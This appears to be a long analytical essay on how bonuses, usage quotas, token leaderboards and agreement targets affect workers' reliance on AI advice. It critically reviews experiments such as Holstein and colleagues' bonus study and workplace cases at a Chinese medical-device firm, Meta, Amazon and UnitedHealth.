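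As AI improves, the best arrangement leaves fewer cases to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and web access, it would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Their help would add only 0.4 percentage points to the 86.4% accuracy that the AI achieves alone. If people instead made every decision after seeing the AI's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to a given estimate from the new model exactly as they did to one from the old. The researchers didn't test this assumption in a new experiment, and they didn't try to design the pay and the division of cases together.

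Automation also means that nobody checks for the mistakes the AI makes when it is confident. Whether that matters depends on how much a mistake costs. If planted errors worked as intended, a firm would pay about 25 pence per case to catch half the mistakes of an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, or £50 for each mistake caught. A few misfiled emails would cost a call centre less than that. A hospital that automated the scans its AI was confident about would save radiologists' time, but a missed tumour costs far more than £50.

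## What happened when people were paid to decide without the AI?

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus for solving cases alone on 180 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for online research. Participants had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph appeared with an AI's label and the AI's confidence in that label, shown as one of four bands from "very low" to "very high". Participants could accept the label or press "solve", which opened a second screen with the 16 categories but without the AI's label.

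The researchers chose 30 images on which they expected a person working alone to do as well as the AI, getting about half right. Earlier annotators had found ten of them hard, but the AI had got those right. Another ten were easy for the annotators, but the AI had got them wrong. On the last ten, people and the AI did about equally well.

They assigned 60 people to each of three pay schemes. Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more.

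| Scheme | Right answer after accepting | Right answer after pressing "solve" |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 6p |
| Uniform bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Case-dependent bonus, AI confidence below 50% | 3p | 9p |
| Case-dependent bonus, AI confidence 50% or more | 3p | 3p |

Holstein and colleagues call the third scheme "dynamic", although they fixed its rule in advance. Participants saw the bonus for each image before they chose.

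The uniform scheme also created its "bonus" by cutting other pay. Solving an image alone paid 6p, the same as without a bonus, but accepting a correct label paid half as much as before. The researchers did this to keep the maximum payout equal across the groups, which makes the comparison fair. But this also means the experiment didn't test what happens when an employer leaves ordinary pay unchanged and adds 3p on top.

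### What the bonuses changed

| | No bonus | Uniform bonus | Case-dependent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Pressed "solve", then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers, as a share of images finished | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's label much less often. In the case-dependent group, people accepted 45.2% of labels on images without a bonus and 10.1% on images with one. Part of that gap would probably have existed anyway, because the bonus applied to images where the AI's confidence was low.

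Accuracy with either bonus differed from the no-bonus group's by only about one percentage point, though Holstein and colleagues conclude that the uniform bonus harmed performance and the case-dependent bonus improved it.

The case-dependent group also finished the fewest images. Multiplying the average number of images finished by the average accuracy gives about 16.3 right answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the uniform bonus and 15.4 with the case-dependent one. So an employer who wanted the most right answers in five minutes would choose the uniform bonus, which the researchers call harmful. If the AI labelled the images people didn't reach and got half of them right, all three groups would end up with about 18.6 right out of 30.

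People in the case-dependent group rated the work as more demanding, by about 0.4 points on a scale where the no-bonus group averaged 4.2. The researchers estimate that this extra strain accounts for 26% of the fall in images finished, but the interval for that share runs from −154% to 225%, so the estimate is very uncertain.

The results by type of image are more interesting:

| Type of image | Outcome | No bonus | Uniform bonus | Case-dependent bonus |
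|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does better | Accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| | Right | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People do better | Accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| | Right | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| About equal | Accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| | Right | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

The case-dependent bonus had its best result, 57.3%, on the images where human judgement was worth most. That is about seven points higher than without a bonus, and Holstein and colleagues treat it as their core finding.

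Judging by the first column, overreliance doesn't seem to have been the bigger problem even without a bonus. On the images where people do better, the no-bonus group accepted 22.1% of the AI's wrong labels and got about 64% of the rest right. If they had solved every image at that rate, they would have gained about 14 points. On the images where the AI does better, they would have gained nearly 19 points by accepting every label. So they lost at least as much by ignoring good advice as by taking bad advice. The same was broadly true of the people who judged Wikipedia statements in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

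### Press "solve", then enter the AI's answer

Participants could also copy the AI, an option the acceptance rule leaves out. The AI's label disappeared when they pressed "solve", but one word isn't hard to remember for a few seconds. They earned the bonus for any right answer on the second screen, even if it matched the AI's.

Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right. Under the uniform scheme, accepting its label earns 0.9 × 3p = 2.7p on average, while copying it earns 0.9 × 6p = 5.4p. Anyone who wants the money should therefore never press "accept", unless the extra click feels like more than 2.7p worth of effort.

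Accepting that label without a bonus would also have earned 5.4p. So for someone willing to copy, the uniform bonus doesn't change the reward for thinking. Without a bonus, accepting is worth 6p × P_AI and honest work is worth 6p × P_H − λ, where P_AI and P_H are the AI's and the person's chances of being right and λ is the effort. With the uniform bonus, copying is worth 6p × P_AI and honest work is worth the same as before. A rational participant would therefore think about the same images and, on the others, copy the AI's label instead of accepting it. This would explain why acceptance fell sharply while accuracy barely changed.

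Copying could also earn people more under the case-dependent bonus. On images with a bonus, a right answer paid 9p after pressing "solve" and 3p after accepting. Holstein and colleagues write that copying gave "no advantage" in this group, but that is true only of the images without a bonus.

The case-dependent scheme can still make people think harder, because it pays more for right answers on images where the AI is weak. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of being right about an image, and the participant has a 55% chance if they put in effort they value at 1p. If a right answer pays 6p, accepting the AI's answer earns 2.4p on average and solving the image earns 3.3p − 1p = 2.3p, so the participant accepts. At 9p, accepting earns 3.6p and solving earns 4.95p − 1p = 3.95p, so the participant solves it.

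An employer could give people the same incentive to think without a bonus for pressing "solve", by paying 9p for any right answer on low-confidence images and 3p on the rest, whichever button they pressed. Nobody would then have a reason to pretend. Holstein and colleagues didn't include a group paid this way, so their experiment can't separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of rewarding independence.

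### How much of the matching was copying?

Some participants were open about what they did. One wrote that even when the AI was correct, they would tend to "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus". Another took the extra payment "if I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up".

The figure of 45.4% still overstates the copying, because honest people also give the same answer as the AI when both are right. Suppose someone solves all 30 images without looking at the AI's labels and correctly answers half of the 15 images that the AI got right. They match the AI on seven or eight images, about a quarter of the 30, not counting any mistakes they share. People in the bonus groups pressed "solve" more often, so they would have matched the AI more often even if all of them had been honest.

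The second participant quoted is a borderline case of gaming. They had looked at the picture and already agreed with the AI, so the answer was partly their own. Without a bonus they would presumably have pressed "accept", and the employer would have got the same answer a few seconds sooner for half the price. The participant hasn't lied to anyone, but this is still gaming, because the employer pays the bonus on the assumption that pressing "solve" means extra independent work.

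The images where the AI does better are stronger evidence of copying. The AI was right on all of these, so every right answer matched the AI's. In the uniform group, 84.1% of answers were right, but people had accepted only 29.7% of the AI's labels. So in roughly 54% of cases, people pressed "solve" and then gave the same answer as the AI, compared with about 8% in the no-bonus group. The participants are unlikely to have worked out so many of these images unaided, because at least four of the six earlier annotators had disagreed about each one.

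They may not have copied the AI's answer blindly, since someone who learns that the AI labelled a grey blur a truck may look again and see the truck too. That person has still relied on the AI, but the answer counts as independent in the experiment. The 13.0% therefore measures only how often people pressed "accept", and their actual reliance on the AI was probably much higher.

A match also doesn't show whether relying on the AI was a good decision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the common practice of calling reliance appropriate when people follow the AI on the cases it gets right and reject it on the others. This practice mixes up two skills: judging how likely the AI is to be right, and choosing well given that judgement. Accepting a label with a 90% chance of being right is sensible, even if the label turns out to be wrong. A bonus can change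 people's choices, but it gives them no information about which labels are wrong.

### Twenty seconds per image

Holstein and colleagues set the uniform bonus so that someone who solved every image would earn as much as someone who accepted every label. Based on an earlier study, they assumed that solving an image takes 20 seconds. At that rate, someone who solved every image would finish 15 in five minutes and get 7.5 right, while someone who accepted every label would finish all 30 and get 15 right. Because the solver gets half as many right, each of the solver's right answers has to pay twice as much, so the researchers added a 3p bonus to the 3p reward.

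The uniform group actually averaged about 11 seconds per image, although they pressed "solve" on most of them. At that speed, someone who solved everything would get about 13.5 right, and the same calculation gives a reward of 5.4p and a bonus of 0.6p, a fifth of the bonus used in the experiment. The group's poor results may therefore be due as much to the size of the bonus as to its being uniform.

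Twenty seconds may have been a fair estimate for honest work, though. The no-bonus group averaged just under 12 seconds per image and accepted about half of the labels. If accepting took four seconds, the images they solved took about 20. That would make the uniform group's speed another sign of copying. The calculation also left out the option of copying all 30 labels, which earns 90p, twice as much as accepting them all.

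### Sixty people who count as thousands

The paper reports that every accuracy difference in the main comparison is highly significant. With 60 people in each group, that is surprising for a difference of one percentage point.

We can check this from the paper's figures. It gives each difference as an effect size *d*, the gap between two groups divided by how much individuals typically vary. For two groups of 60, the usual test statistic is t = d × √30, or about 5.5 times *d*. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if *t* is beyond about 2 in either direction. We calculated *t* this way for the last column below and did not reanalyze the raw answers.

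| Difference from the no-bonus group | d | Reported t | t implied by 60 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, uniform bonus | −0.10 | −6.01 | −0.55 |
| Accuracy, case-dependent bonus | 0.09 | 5.04 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy where people do better, case-dependent bonus | 0.25 | 9.69 | 1.4 |
| Accepting the AI's label, uniform bonus | −1.59 | −133.48 | −8.7 |
| Accepting the AI's label, case-dependent bonus | −1.34 | −97.06 | −7.3 |
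| Matching the AI after "solve", uniform bonus | 1.68 | 42.80 | 9.2 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the changes in which button people pressed and how often they then matched the AI, but it could explain the differences in accuracy. By this arithmetic, the uniform bonus lowered accuracy by about one point, give or take four. The case-dependent bonus raised accuracy on the images where people do better by about seven points, give or take eleven, which is promising but could easily be due to chance.

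The weighting described in the paper's appendix probably explains the reported values. Some people finished more images than others, so Holstein and colleagues gave each person a weight of n/(p(1 − p)), where n is the number of images finished and p is the share they got right (or, for reliance, the share of labels they accepted). Someone who got 64% of 26 images right has a weight of 26/(0.64 × 0.36), or about 113. Weights like this are a standard way to give more influence to more precise measurements. But if the software treats a weight of 113 as 113 separate observations, 60 people count as nearly 7,000 observations, and the first row's *t* comes out at about −5.9, very close to the −6.01 in the paper. The same calculation also reproduces the second row well, but this explanation is an inference because Holstein and colleagues don't specify how they used the weights in the test.

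The weights also distort the averages because they depend on each person's acceptance rate. Suppose one person accepts 10% of 30 labels and another accepts 50%. The ordinary average is 30%, but the first person's weight is 333 and the second's is 120, so the weighted average is about 21%. People who almost never pressed "accept" therefore pulled the bonus groups' figures down. Averaging the results for the three types of image, which each made up a third of the set, gives acceptance rates of about 48%, 21% and 33% instead of 50.5%, 13.0% and 19.9%. These figures also rest on weighted results, so they aren't exact, but the bonuses clearly reduced acceptance by less than the headline figures suggest.

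For accuracy, the same averaging gives 64.2%, 64.1% and 68.1%. The harm from the uniform bonus disappears, and the benefit of the case-dependent bonus grows from one percentage point to four. Neither effect is well established, because both depend so heavily on which average is used.

Holstein and colleagues also argue that the case-dependent bonus worked by directing effort to the right images, because the rise in accuracy was statistically significant only on images with a bonus. But accuracy rose by 1.3 points on those images and 1.0 points on the others, and even if both rises are real, they are nearly the same size.

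### Paying for right answers instead

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment yet. Other researchers have run larger experiments, but they paid people for being right, not for deciding without the AI.

In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people took part in five experiments. They answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The experiment that reminded them of this before every question had 843 participants:

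| | Declined to answer | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more right. But they were still far worse off than people who had no AI: at these rates, someone with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents. Declining every question would cost nothing. Paying for accuracy reduced overreliance slightly, even without a bonus for independence. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't tell participants when the AI was wrong, so even those who cared about the money had little evidence that its advice was bad.

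People learned to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones in an experiment that Shaw and Nave describe in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 450 people reasoning problems and an AI assistant secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after each problem whether they were right. Among people who consulted the assistant, this group rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. An employer should want both results, and a bonus for working without the AI is unlikely to produce them.

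It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the money, because everyone who got the pay also got the feedback. On a problem without the assistant, the group that got both was right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the other group. So much of the improvement may have come from people working harder on the problems, whatever they thought of the AI.

Pay for accuracy can also make people rely more on an algorithm. In *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with an algorithm's advice. Those with financial incentives relied on the advice more than those on fixed pay. Experiments from 1986 and 1990 had found the reverse, apparently because participants with incentives tried harder to do the work themselves.

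These results are compatible if pay for accuracy mainly makes people care more about being right. They would then rely on the AI more or less depending on how good they think it is, which they may misjudge. This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different tasks and kinds of AI. But it suggests that pay for accuracy has an advantage over a bonus for working alone, which rewards people for rejecting the advice, or appearing to, however good it is.

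Two experiments found that pay for accuracy made little difference, and both paid only people who reached a cut-off. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, in cases where a second, fact-checking AI had low confidence. Some were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% right. With the bonus, accuracy went from 67.3% to 68.9% among people without AI help, and from 73.3% to 72.4% among people who saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. Neither change was significant. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did clearly worse on the cases it got wrong, with or without the bonus.

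A bonus for reaching a set percentage of correct ratings also gives people a reason to do fewer ratings. A rater who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching 80% on six ratings, but only a 19% chance on 25. Raters who were offered the bonus did work more slowly, though they may have been taking more care. One encouraging result was that, among people without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the cases the AI got wrong, which also tended to be harder for people.

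In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them could win 75p by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but the prize had no meaningful effect. An average participant could expect to win only about 7.5p for checking ten tables. A prize also can't help people spot errors they don't know enough to recognise. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

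Changing the effort required had a clearer effect than changing the pay. When Beck and colleagues required people to type in the correct value for each figure they marked as wrong, people marked fewer figures and missed more errors. This fits the acceptance rule, since the requirement makes disagreeing with the AI more tiring. Overall accuracy didn't suffer, because people also raised fewer false alarms. An employer worried about overreliance might do better to make suggestions easy to reject than to pay people for rejecting them.

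Other studies vary the penalty for mistakes. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) told people their potential bonus in advance and deducted from it for each wrong answer. According to its subtitle, this pressure improved decisions made with AI. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have registered a trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, in which they expect people to pay more for access to an AI as the penalty for mistakes rises.

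People may also avoid an AI for reasons other than money. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), every participant was paid only for performance, but some were told that a member of the research team would review how much they used the AI's recommendations. Those participants used the recommendations less and got fewer answers right. Workers may likewise take a bonus for pressing "solve" as a sign of what their employer wants to see. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, some of the people who stopped pressing "accept" may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted, as well as earn an extra 3p.

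## What happens when workers are required to use or follow AI?

Some employers worry less about staff relying on AI too much than about staff barely using it, and a few have made using it compulsory. They can set two kinds of target. Under a *usage target*, people must use the AI a set amount, such as asking it 20 questions a day, but can ignore its answers. Under an *agreement target*, their decisions must match the AI's a set share of the time. At the call centre, for example, staff might have to file 95% of emails under the category the AI suggests.

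An operator can meet the usage target by asking the AI pointless questions, which wastes time and computing power but need not affect callers. The easiest way to meet the agreement target is to stop disagreeing with the AI, and then its mistakes reach callers.

### Two hundred queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that had built its own AI assistant. The assistant could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files that staff otherwise had to look through separately. With its help, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. The company opened it to staff on 1 March 2025, but by the end of the month only 14.8% had asked it anything.

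On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all non-production staff, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once got a formal warning. People who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The order got many people to try the tool. By the end of April, 46% had used it at least once. By the end of June, after three months of compulsory use, 59.1% had, so about four in ten still hadn't asked it a question. Every branch got the order at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show how many people would have started anyway. But the jump in April was so sharp that the order probably caused most of it.

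Many of those who did use the assistant did just enough to meet the target. Under the 200-query rule, 12% of active users in a typical month submitted exactly 200 queries, and only 5% went above 220. Users also put off many of their queries until the end of the month. Each of the last few days accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

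Gong and colleagues had the full text of every query, so they could examine how people reached 200, which the spike alone can't show. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same person in the same month. They also gave an AI model each person's job and department and had it sort the queries into clearly work-related, loosely work-related, and personal or off-task. Its labels closely matched those of three human judges on a sample of 1,000.

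Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. Examples of off-task queries include a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether cooking deep-sea fish in an air fryer destroys the omega-3.

The 31% is only a rough measure of gaming. Some of those queries were probably innocent, since people do repeat a question in the hope of a better answer. But changing one word was enough to stop a query from counting as repeated, and the classifier accepted a single product name as clearly work-related. A worker could therefore have typed in the company's catalogue line by line and read none of the answers without having any queries flagged. The true share of pointless queries could well be higher.

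### Halving the target

Branches complained that 200 queries took too long to produce, and in July headquarters cut the target to 100 without having looked at what people were asking. Headquarters announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches adopted it at once while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight later in the year. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

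This muddle gave the researchers something close to an experiment. Suppose staff in a branch that switches go from 100 queries a month to 70, while staff in a branch that hasn't switched go from 100 to 98. The second branch suggests that use would have fallen by 2 anyway, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a fall of 28. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison across all the branches:

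| Effect of the lower target, per employee per month | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

The average fell by 28.7 rather than 100 because it includes everyone who had asked few or no questions. About 90% of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries.

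The method assumes that without the new target, AI use would have moved in parallel across branches. It did before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would adopt the new target. When the researchers also allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated fall in work-related queries grew from 2.7 to 8.7. Repeated or off-task queries still made up most of the total decline, but their share was 73% rather than 90%, so the 90% figure is less certain than it appears.

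The average also combines two opposite responses. The table below shows results separately for people who had submitted 180 to 220 queries in at least one month under the old target and for everyone else.

| | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Other work-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had come close to 200 | −59.3 | −39.3 | −20.0 |
| Everyone else | +1.4 | −12.9 | +14.3 |

The lower target therefore reduced work-related queries from the people who had been meeting the old one. It is unclear whether the company lost anything useful, because some of those queries may have been the catalogue kind. The rise among everyone else makes sense if the old target of 200 had seemed out of reach. Someone who would manage 90 at most had little reason to try, like the salesperson stuck on 60 sales with a week to go.

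People also asked more specific questions. The classifier gave its top relevance score to queries about a particular daily task that mentioned a product and a customer, dataset or similar detail. These queries rose by 11.5 per employee per month, from an earlier average of roughly 12 to 15. Perhaps people took more care when they had to ask fewer questions. But they may also have been splitting one detailed question into several vague ones to meet the higher quota, as operators split calls, and stopped when it fell. The queries would then look better even if nobody got more help from the AI.

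### What the rise in sales can show

The company had individual results for only one group, just over 500 sales staff in eight branches. Their monthly sales rose by 7% after their branch switched. The estimate stays about the same when the researchers leave out any one branch, which is reassuring with so few branches.

Still, a 7% gain in sales is large given that sales staff sent only about 30 fewer queries a month. If a working month is 170 hours, 7% of it is about 12 hours, so each of those queries would have had to take 24 minutes for the saved time alone to explain the gain. The paper's own correlations also imply a smaller gain. Each extra repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales, so removing 28 of them would be associated with a gain of 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate.

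Timing might explain some of the rest, because the rush at the end of the month could have kept salespeople from their customers just when they were trying to close deals. People may also have worked better once the company stopped asking for something they thought was silly. Or the branches that passed on the news may have changed other things at the same time, although their sales showed no sign of rising beforehand. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the possible mechanisms. The true effect may also be near the bottom of the interval. I put most weight on the weaker conclusion that halving the target didn't hurt sales, which still counts against the view that more AI use is always better.

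Gaming continued after the target fell from 200 queries to 100, with 11% of active users submitting exactly 100. But 25% exceeded the new target by more than 10%, compared with only 5% under the old one, which makes the count more informative. Under the old target, someone with a real use for 130 queries and someone with a real use for ten would both have padded their counts to 200. Under the new one, the first can stop at 130 while the second pads to 100, so the company can tell them apart.

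Headquarters changed only the level of the target, not what it counted. Nobody tried a target of 50 or no target at all, so the study can't show which level is best. It also can't show whether the original order was worthwhile, because every branch received it at the same time.

### Token leaderboards

Software companies often count *tokens*, the roughly four-character chunks of text that an AI model processes. Raising this count to look productive is called "tokenmaxxing".

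One Meta employee built an internal leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's AI model Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it showed the top 250 users in a company of more than 85,000 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Some people left AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running for hours to raise their token totals. The top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens.

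Amazon had a similar ranking called Kirorank. In May 2026 the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that some employees were setting up agents to do needless work. Amazon had told staff that token statistics wouldn't count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were looking at them. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after management told them they weren't using AI enough.

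These reports show that people inflated their AI use, but not how many did. A high token count doesn't prove gaming, since an engineer running several agents on real work will also use a lot of tokens.

Under the Chinese company's quota, an employee could stop after 200 queries, but a leaderboard gives employees a reason to keep going so they can overtake others. Agents make this worse because they can produce tokens while their owner sleeps. In the earlier worked example, the best bonus rate was 0.2 when a unit of gaming added two to the count. If it adds 100, the best rate falls to 1/(1² + 100²), or about 0.0001. A measure this easy to inflate is hardly worth rewarding, even before counting what the employer pays for the tokens.

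Both companies distanced themselves from the leaderboards. Claudeonomics went down two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it, and Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it without being asked by the company. Amazon said a group of employees had created Kirorank to raise awareness of AI. Mediaweek quotes its spokesperson as saying the ranking "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". These accounts may be true, but staff were also responding to pressure from management. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and Meta had announced that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026.

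Amazon scrapped Kirorank. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, the company now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", based on how regularly developers use AI to write meaningful code. This is closer to the goal than a token count, but it still gives developers a reason to use AI when they could fix a bug faster by hand.

In October Amazon published a memo that called token use and similar metrics "deeply flawed" but defended them. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) summarises Amazon's argument that the metrics have correlated well with the results it wants, and that its leaders expect this to continue for some time. This correlation is a weak reason to reward people for the metrics, because it can fail once people have a reason to raise the measure, as happened at the job-training centres. The correlation may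 also exist because the best teams were the first to take up AI.

The memo's practical advice is better. It tells managers to ask why some teams use AI least and to check whether the heaviest users are delivering more. It also tells engineers to report it as a finding when AI doesn't help. Managers who follow this advice use the count to decide where to ask questions. But an engineer who wants to avoid those questions can still raise their count by leaving an agent running.

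Meta went further, telling engineers in September that it would not use "AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, traces the reversal through reports by The Information and WIRED. WIRED confirmed the message with three employees and reported that new review guidelines had dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion.

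A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always judged people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. But Long Yue (2026), citing The Information's reporting in an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, writes that token use was among the hundreds of metrics that Meta's performance system tracked. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can track a number without using it to judge anyone. Employees can't see what managers do with the number, though, so it makes sense for them to act as if it counts.

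Cost was probably part of the reason for the change. In June, Meta warned employees in a memo to about 6,000 of them that internal AI costs were running into the billions, and announced budgets from 2027. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had earlier said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. He had added, "No limit". In a separate memo, Bosworth wrote that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind".

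Counting AI usage can also put people who are away from work at a disadvantage. About two dozen employees whom Meta laid off in May have sued the company, saying that people on sick or family leave couldn't build up usage and were penalized for it. Meta denies this.

Dropping the metric may not reduce AI use much. Meta is encouraging staff to try a new agent called Hatch, which employees told WIRED uses far more tokens than earlier tools. Long reports that AI agents already help with 93% of Meta's code changes. When use is that common, managers would learn very little about who is good at the job by counting who uses AI, even if no one gamed the count.

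### Keeping within 1% of a prediction

The best-known alleged case of an agreement target comes from American health insurance. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each older or disabled person they cover, so an insurer saves money when a patient leaves a nursing home sooner. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owned naviHealth, which managed nursing home stays. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with past patients to predict how many days of care they would need.

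Casey Ross and Bob Herman published *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* in the health news outlet STAT in November 2023. According to internal documents they obtained, the target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, down from 3% the year before.

On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, one extra day would miss it. If it applied to the average across 30 such patients, a case manager could exceed the predictions by six days in total. People with the same diagnosis recover at quite different speeds, so no honest forecast of individual stays could be expected to be accurate to within 1%.

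Former employees told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One former case manager, Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork.

UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides what it pays for. It says the tool is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This doesn't directly contradict the documents, because a doctor could formally make every decision to stop paying even if the case managers who prepared the file were under pressure to match the prediction. The dispute is about whether that happened, and how often.

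The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, also in November 2023. They claim that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed against a denial won about nine times out of ten. That is a poor estimate, because by the families' own account only about 0.2% of members appeal, and people with strong cases are presumably more likely to do so. The high success rate still suggests that some patients with equally strong cases never appealed.

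In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, which allege that UnitedHealth broke its contract with members and failed to deal with them in good faith. The contract claim depends largely on plan documents which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling let the case move towards the exchange of evidence but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

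A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase came before the 1% target, and the figures don't show what caused it.

### What an override is worth

When staff are free to reject the AI's advice, each rejection, or override, can help the organisation identify where the advice is wrong. Suppose an algorithm predicts the length of stay for 100 patients and is right about 80. The other 20 need to stay longer than predicted. Case managers who know the patients override 15 of the 20 wrong predictions and 5 of the 80 correct ones.

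| | Prediction right | Prediction too short | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case manager is free and agrees | 75 | 5 | 94% |
| Case manager is free and overrides | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Case manager has to agree | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A prediction has an 80% chance of being right before anyone reviews it. If case managers are free to disagree, their agreement raises that chance to 94%, and an override lowers it to 25%. If they have to agree with every prediction, their agreement leaves the chance at 80%, so the company is paying for a review that adds no information about whether the prediction is right.

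Fifteen patients who would have got extra days no longer do. The company also loses a way to improve the algorithm. If most of those 15 lived alone, for example, the company could have learned from the overrides that the algorithm left out an important factor.

The company's records may even make the algorithm look more accurate than before. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, most patients will leave on about that day, so the predictions will closely match actual stays. A new version trained on those records would learn to predict when the insurer stops paying rather than when patients recover.

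A looser target does some of the same damage. Suppose case managers must agree with 95% of predictions, which allows five overrides per 100 patients. They might save them for the clearest cases, but someone who has used all five by the 20th of the month has to turn down a sixth patient, however ill. A manager who sees overrides fall from 20% to 5% also can't tell whether the algorithm has improved or the staff have given up. (The bonus for solving alone had the reverse fault, since it made disagreement with the AI, or the appearance of it, less informative.)

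Employers have a reasonable case for limiting overrides, because people often make bad ones. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied firms that gave job applicants a test and let managers hire against its recommendation. Hires were worse under managers who did so more often. The people who judged Wikipedia statements also followed the AI too rarely. But researchers could discover these mistakes only because the managers and participants were free to disagree. An employer with the same evidence could reasonably let the AI decide those cases, which costs less than paying people to agree with it.

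### Changing what the model sees

Workers who can't overrule a model can sometimes change the information they give it. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl describe an early case, based on roughly 240,000 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank. A statistical model rated each applicant from hard facts such as income, and the bank rejected anyone whose rating did not meet a cut-off. Loan officers had no say in the decision, but they entered the facts, and their pay depended on how much they lent.

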